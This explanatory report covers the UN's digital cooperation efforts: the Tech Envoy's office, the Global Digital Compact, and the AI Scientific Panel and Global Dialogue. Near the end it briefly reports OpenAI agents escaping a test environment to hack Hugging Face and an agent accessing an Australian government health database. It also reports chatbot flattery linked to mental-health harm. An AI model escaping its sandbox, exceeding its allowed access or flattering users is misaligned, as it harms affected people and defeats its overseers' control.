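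Even so, the office supported eight round tables with over 100 governments, UN entities, companies and civil society groups, and worked with the UN's economic and social department on the survey of digital projects across the UN. It also helped with capacity building, one of the promises that are hard to trace in the UN's other updates. ITU and the UN Development Programme launched their joint facility for digital training in May 2021, and that December they launched the wider capacity-building network with the envoy's office. A round table led by UN Women, Mexico and Canada produced a definition of digital inclusion, which is useful for measurement but much less than the coalition Guterres had promised.

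### The holders of the post

Guterres announced on 22 January 2021 that the first envoy would be Fabrizio Hochschild, who had led the follow-up to the High-level Panel's report. Within days he placed Hochschild on leave while UN investigators examined complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, Reuters reported. A spokesman said Guterres had learned of the allegations only after the announcement. Hochschild denied wrongdoing and later contested the investigation's findings, which the UN did not publish. Lederer's *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims* reports that Guterres dismissed him after a year-long investigation. The UN gave no reasons because the process was confidential.

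Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general in the economic and social department, ran the office in the meantime. In June 2022, Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat trained as an engineer, who had been ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had led the High-level Panel's secretariat with Kurbalija. The UN had gone nearly a year and a half without a working envoy, when the Roadmap's promises most needed a senior advocate.

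Guterres's selection of Hochschild drew criticism apart from the complaints. PassBlue reported that Hochschild's unit had produced the Roadmap, which outlined the envoy's duties, and had then written a confidential proposal that led to his new job. A Western diplomat told the site that the UN would normally ask member states to nominate candidates. Some states also objected to Hochschild's limited experience with technology, and he called himself "a relative newcomer to the tech field".

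Civil society groups had warned about this in November 2020, when they sent Guterres a position paper backed by ninety organisations. It asked for an open process with a clear timetable and for an envoy with expertise in internet governance, technology and human rights. The groups also wanted the envoy to monitor the UN's partnerships with technology companies, a task the Roadmap does not include. When the post became vacant, they wrote again in APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper on the modalities for the appointment* (2022), welcoming the UN's decision to advertise the post and asking for the names of all applicants, the shortlist, the dates of each step, and declarations from shortlisted candidates that they had no commercial conflicts of interest. The digital rights group Access Now made a similar appeal two weeks later (Access Now, *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*).

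A Secretary-General has wide discretion over senior appointments, and some good candidates might not apply if their current employers could find out. That is a reason to withhold the full list of applicants and a weaker reason to withhold a shortlist, but it does not apply to the timetable or to declarations of interest. The demand for declarations was especially reasonable because the envoy would deal with technology companies on the UN's behalf.

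### From envoy to permanent office

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked Guterres for a proposal on the future of the envoy's office. The General Assembly acted on the proposal on 24 December, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the envoy's office on 1 January 2025. Gill stayed in charge under a new title. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists five functions. Three repeat the Roadmap almost word for word: to be an advocate and focal point, to advise UN leaders on technology, and to facilitate discussion among all stakeholders. The two new functions are to strengthen coordination across the UN system, which the envoy's office had done informally, and to support the Compact's implementation. The coordination mandate still does not allow the office to instruct agencies.

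Member states approved only part of the money Guterres requested. He had asked for about $8.5 million for 2025 to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, including $3.3 million for the Compact, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). He wanted ten new posts for the new office and wanted to move six of the envoy's posts from donations to the regular budget, which all member states pay into. The Assembly's advisory committee on budgets supported the six transfers but opposed all ten new posts, and CADE reports that member states followed its guidance. They approved $2.9 million and seven posts for the entire Pact, according to IISD. The transferred posts no longer depended on donors, which gave the office a small but steadier base.

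Guterres sought more money for the office in his proposed budget for 2026. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and largely accepted his proposal to cut almost 19 per cent of staff posts. These totals do not show how the office fared, but it is unlikely to grow quickly while other departments are losing staff.

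AI now takes up much of the work of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The main menu on its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* web page lists three fields: the Compact, AI governance and digital public infrastructure, which covers shared systems such as digital identity and payments. In the Roadmap, AI was one of eight areas.

### Is one coordinator a good idea?

The first argument for a coordinator is the large number of digital projects that the UN's survey found. A ministry with two or three people working on digital policy cannot search them all, and no single agency has much reason to know what the others offer. A central office that can direct the ministry to the right agency is useful, costs little, and does not need authority over anyone.

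Coordinating the agencies is harder to justify. The budget committee worried about duplication, because the UN already had coordinating bodies such as the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN bodies meet. It wanted a comprehensive map of these arrangements and the gaps between them before the office expanded. Guterres had promised in 2020 to map the UN's digital functions and look for room to consolidate them (75), but the survey of projects evidently did not settle who should coordinate whom. Member states have not treated the office as the only coordinator. In the December 2025 review, they invited ITU, as secretariat of another group of UN agencies, to set up a task force on financing.

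A central office also moves influence from Geneva to New York. ITU, the UN human rights office and the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat are all in Geneva, where diplomats and outside experts have worked on technical questions for years. The envoy's seat on the Leadership Panel gave a New York office a voice in the Forum, and engineers and campaigners may find it harder to be heard in New York, where UN politics revolves around governments. The effect on poorer countries is less clear. Every member state has a mission in New York, but some of the smallest have none in Geneva, so they may find it easier to take part in New York. The budget committee also saw a need for the office to have staff in the UN's regional commissions, which would help countries far from both cities.

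The larger weakness is that an entry point solves only part of the problem in paragraph 67. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that many governments cannot use the representation they already have because they lack technical experts, staff to prepare a position or money to send anyone. Schoemaker works at the United Nations University and favours a strong UN role, but this argument counts against relying on coordination alone. An envoy can tell a government which meeting matters, but the government may still be unable to attend. Like the AI Advisory Body, the office cannot get anyone a seat in forums outside the UN.

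Schoemaker also thinks that the UN's instruments on AI, data and connectivity share a secretariat "but little else", and wants the next Secretary-General to agree on a common purpose for them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor after ten straw polls, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general might have to fill in. The envoy's office does not depend on Guterres staying, because it is now based on a General Assembly decision. Its influence is less secure, since agencies have more reason to cooperate with an envoy who has the Secretary-General's support, and a caretaker would probably have little time for disputes between agencies.

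## From the Roadmap to the Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies

The envoy's office became permanent because of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI that member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, they also promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting about how to govern it. Histories of the Compact often begin with the Roadmap or the report behind it. EU Cyber Direct's *The Global Digital Compact*, for example, says the Compact's proposed aims build on the High-level Panel's recommendations, which "paved the way" for the Roadmap. This order of events is correct, but the evidence that each step caused the next is stronger for some steps than for others.

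### How far the Compact goes back to the Roadmap

The idea of one general agreement is older than the Roadmap. In 2019 the High-level Panel suggested that the UN mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation", which would set out shared values, principles and objectives. The eventual Compact fits that description well. In the Roadmap, Guterres concentrated on the Technology Envoy and the Internet Governance Forum, and the closest he came to a text for all states was the much narrower statement on trust and security.

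In September 2020, member states adopted a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary. In its paragraph on digital cooperation, they called for a "shared vision" and for safe and affordable access for all, which was also the Roadmap's goal for connectivity. Guterres had launched the Roadmap three months earlier, so some influence is plausible. But the High-level Panel had already written of a shared vision in its 2019 report, and the states cited neither document in that paragraph.

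The best evidence for the Roadmap's influence is *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation that Guterres published in September 2021 in response to the declaration's request for recommendations. He proposed that governments, companies and civil society prepare a Global Digital Compact for a "Summit of the Future", and wrote that they would be building on the Roadmap's recommendations. He suggested that the compact cover connectivity, the fragmentation of the internet, people's control over their data, human rights online, misleading content and the regulation of AI. However, Guterres was citing his own earlier report, and the most important part of his proposal, a negotiated agreement with a set date, was not in the Roadmap.

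Guterres developed the proposal in a policy brief, the UN's *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). In its summary and introduction, he traced the Compact to *Our Common Agenda* and the 2020 declaration, without mentioning the Roadmap. He repeated many of the Roadmap's themes, including the complaint that there were too many sets of AI principles. But he wrote more sharply about AI, saying that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot and that industry self-regulation was not enough.

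The library federation IFLA, in its *UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief on the Global Digital Compact* (2023), called Guterres's brief the latest step in his work on digital cooperation. States did not have to use it. Advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, complained in *FOC-AN Proactive Advice UN Global Digital Compact Process* (2023) that some of the brief's themes did not match the areas set for the negotiations, which left it unclear how his suggestions would feed into the talks.

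Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact in 2024. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, asked the General Assembly to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. It then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

The Roadmap may also have shaped the Compact through the AI Advisory Body, which Guterres first proposed in the Roadmap. The body published its final report three days before the Compact's adoption, when drafts already included a scientific panel and a dialogue, so that report's influence can only have been limited. Its interim report of December 2023, which called for regular scientific assessments of AI, is a more likely influence. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces its origin only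 as far back as the Compact.

### What states kept, dropped and added

The Compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, spreading the benefits of the digital economy, keeping online space safe and respectful of human rights, governing data responsibly, and improving the international governance of AI. Most of the Roadmap's areas fit under them.

| Roadmap area | In the Compact |
|---|---|
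| Global connectivity | Kept, with a promise to connect schools and hospitals that builds on Giga |
| Digital public goods | Kept, and extended to shared public systems such as digital identity |
| Digital inclusion | Kept, and linked to the digital economy |
| Digital capacity-building | Kept |
| Digital human rights | Kept, with a promise to refrain from internet shutdowns |
| Artificial intelligence | Expanded from one advisory body to two permanent-looking institutions and work on standards and funding |
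| Digital trust and security | Narrowed to online safety and false information, with no separate universal statement |
| Global digital cooperation | Kept, with support for the Internet Governance Forum and a request for a proposal on the envoy's office |

The Compact's main addition is data governance, which has its own objective. The Roadmap discussed data mostly as something to share or protect. States also asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance.

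The largest omission from the UN's *Global Digital Compact* is military AI. In the Roadmap, Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and he raised AI in warfare again in the 2023 brief. A June 2024 draft of the Compact still listed humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, among the foundations of digital cooperation, but negotiators later limited the whole Compact to the "non-military domain". That made agreement easier, but it also kept some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside the scope of the institutions that followed.

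On AI, states promised to establish the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue. They asked standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards and promised partnerships to help developing countries build skills and access computing. The AI Advisory Body had wanted a global fund, but states asked Guterres only for options for voluntary financing.

When Guterres wrote "I intend" in the Roadmap, he could commit his own staff and little else. Governments adopted the *Global Digital Compact* through the General Assembly, which can create a body, fund it from the UN's budget and order a review of the results. Diplomats can also hold a government to text it has accepted, even if it isn't legally binding. But governments could remove or soften what they disliked, and they left out the annual Digital Cooperation Forum that Guterres had suggested in 2023. Under paragraph 64 of the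 Compact, each state will carry out the agreement while "respecting national policies and priorities", which gives a reluctant government an easy excuse. Companies took part in consultations but had no vote, and the Compact only invites them to endorse it.

### The design of the two AI bodies

The Compact left the details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to further negotiation. Consultations began in January 2025, and negotiators had gone through a first draft five times by mid-May, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

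| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | All governments, with companies, civil society and academics |
| Who leads | Two co-chairs whom the members elect, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Two co-chairs whom the Assembly's president appoints for each meeting, with the same balance |
| How often | One report a year, plus short briefs on particular subjects | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
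| Product | A summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but recommends none | A summary by the co-chairs |

Guterres had to hold an open call for experts and recommend 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to disclose them. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

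Both bodies must stay out of military matters, and neither can require a company or a state to hand over information. The Secretariat has to support them from existing resources, supplemented by donations. The AI Advisory Body had proposed quarterly digests and a second meeting each year, but states agreed to neither. The resolution contains nothing on reporting AI incidents.

The Scientific Panel's independence was the hardest point in the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of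 the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms.

Oweke contrasts this with the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, where governments help to set the questions and approve the summaries. This process takes six to seven years per cycle, but governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved. The Scientific Panel is much faster and has no such approval step. Because states could not agree on principles to guide it, they also left open who would write its rules of procedure. The British representative later asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

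### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's 40 nominees. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's account of the meeting. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

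The American representative cited sovereignty and called both AI bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's account gives no reason for either decision. Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

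The American charge that resolution 79/325 amounts to regulation is wrong, since the Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy and the Global Dialogue makes no rules. The concern that the process could lead to regulation has more substance. In Geneva five months later, Guterres stressed the need for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to verify them, as the co-chair of one session recalled in a UN transcript. States would be regulating AI if they adopted such baselines.

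Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, Uruguay regretted the call for a vote. The bloc wants an international framework that gives its members a fair say in global AI governance. China asked the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The European Union prioritized scientific independence.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva meeting

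The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members released a *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Their central warning, according to the page introducing the report, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. They also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

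Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) highlight several of the findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are doubling their capacity to do software work every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The members also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. On the divide between countries, they concluded that access to AI tools is not enough without the capacity to influence how AI develops.

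A doubling time of four to seven months means growth of three to eight times in a year, so an annual report can be badly out of date before the next one appears. The short briefs are meant to help with this. In September the Scientific Panel published one on AI agents, describing how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months is quick for the UN, but the drawback, as Oweke points out, is that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

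The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. That position is difficult to maintain in public. At the Security Council in September, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The proposals are sensible, but governments may not distinguish Bengio's own views from those of the other 39 members.

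The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In his opening speech, Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the meeting's mandate.

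Organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that, in these submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A government whose country has few AI specialists and little computing power may reasonably see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger.

The meeting produced no negotiated text. On 8 September the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary, which does not oblige governments to act. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of convergence the co-chairs saw, which few governments would dispute: governments must weigh AI's benefits against its risks; gaps in computing, skills and institutions need sustained investment; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;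 and no government or company can govern AI alone.

Even on human rights, the national statements differed. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights law. A country can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, but the post presents universal access to AI as a more promising basis for commitments.

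### A seat for everyone, and power elsewhere

The Global Dialogue narrows the gap in representation that Guterres described in 2020. The 118 countries that the AI Advisory Body found outside every initiative it examined can now attend a meeting on formally equal terms with the United States and China. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the Dialogue came when other opportunities for international cooperation were shrinking fast.

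A seat is worth less to a government that cannot staff it, though, and many of these governments asked for computing power and training, which neither AI body has the money to provide. The breadth of the forum also makes agreement harder. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that universality gives the UN its legitimacy but also its greatest difficulty, getting all countries to agree on more than the minimum they can all accept.

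The Scientific Panel's own figures support the case against relying on the forum. Two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the United States, which holds most of it, rejects the project. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026). The Security Council can bind all member states, but the United States can veto its resolutions.

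China took the opposite position and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, twenty-nine countries, few of them African and none Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The United States has gathered partners around Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Both countries could therefore work through these groups if they dislike the UN process.

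The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. De Mooij reports that they reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which is more than the Global Dialogue has achieved on that subject. But such a deal leaves out other countries that an incident may affect. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A shared definition of an incident and a channel for reporting one would help a country in that position, and neither requires the UN to control a company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked the Security Council for a reporting system, so incident reporting may be the easiest way for a universal forum to be of practical use.

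The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Compact. De Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) dates that review to September 2027 and suggests using the Scientific Panel's findings to structure the talks. The first co-chairs acknowledged that governments still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

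Guterres will have left office by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for the UN's work on AI. At the review, the General Assembly can also decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form. The Scientific Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution sets no place or date for a Global Dialogue after the one in New York.
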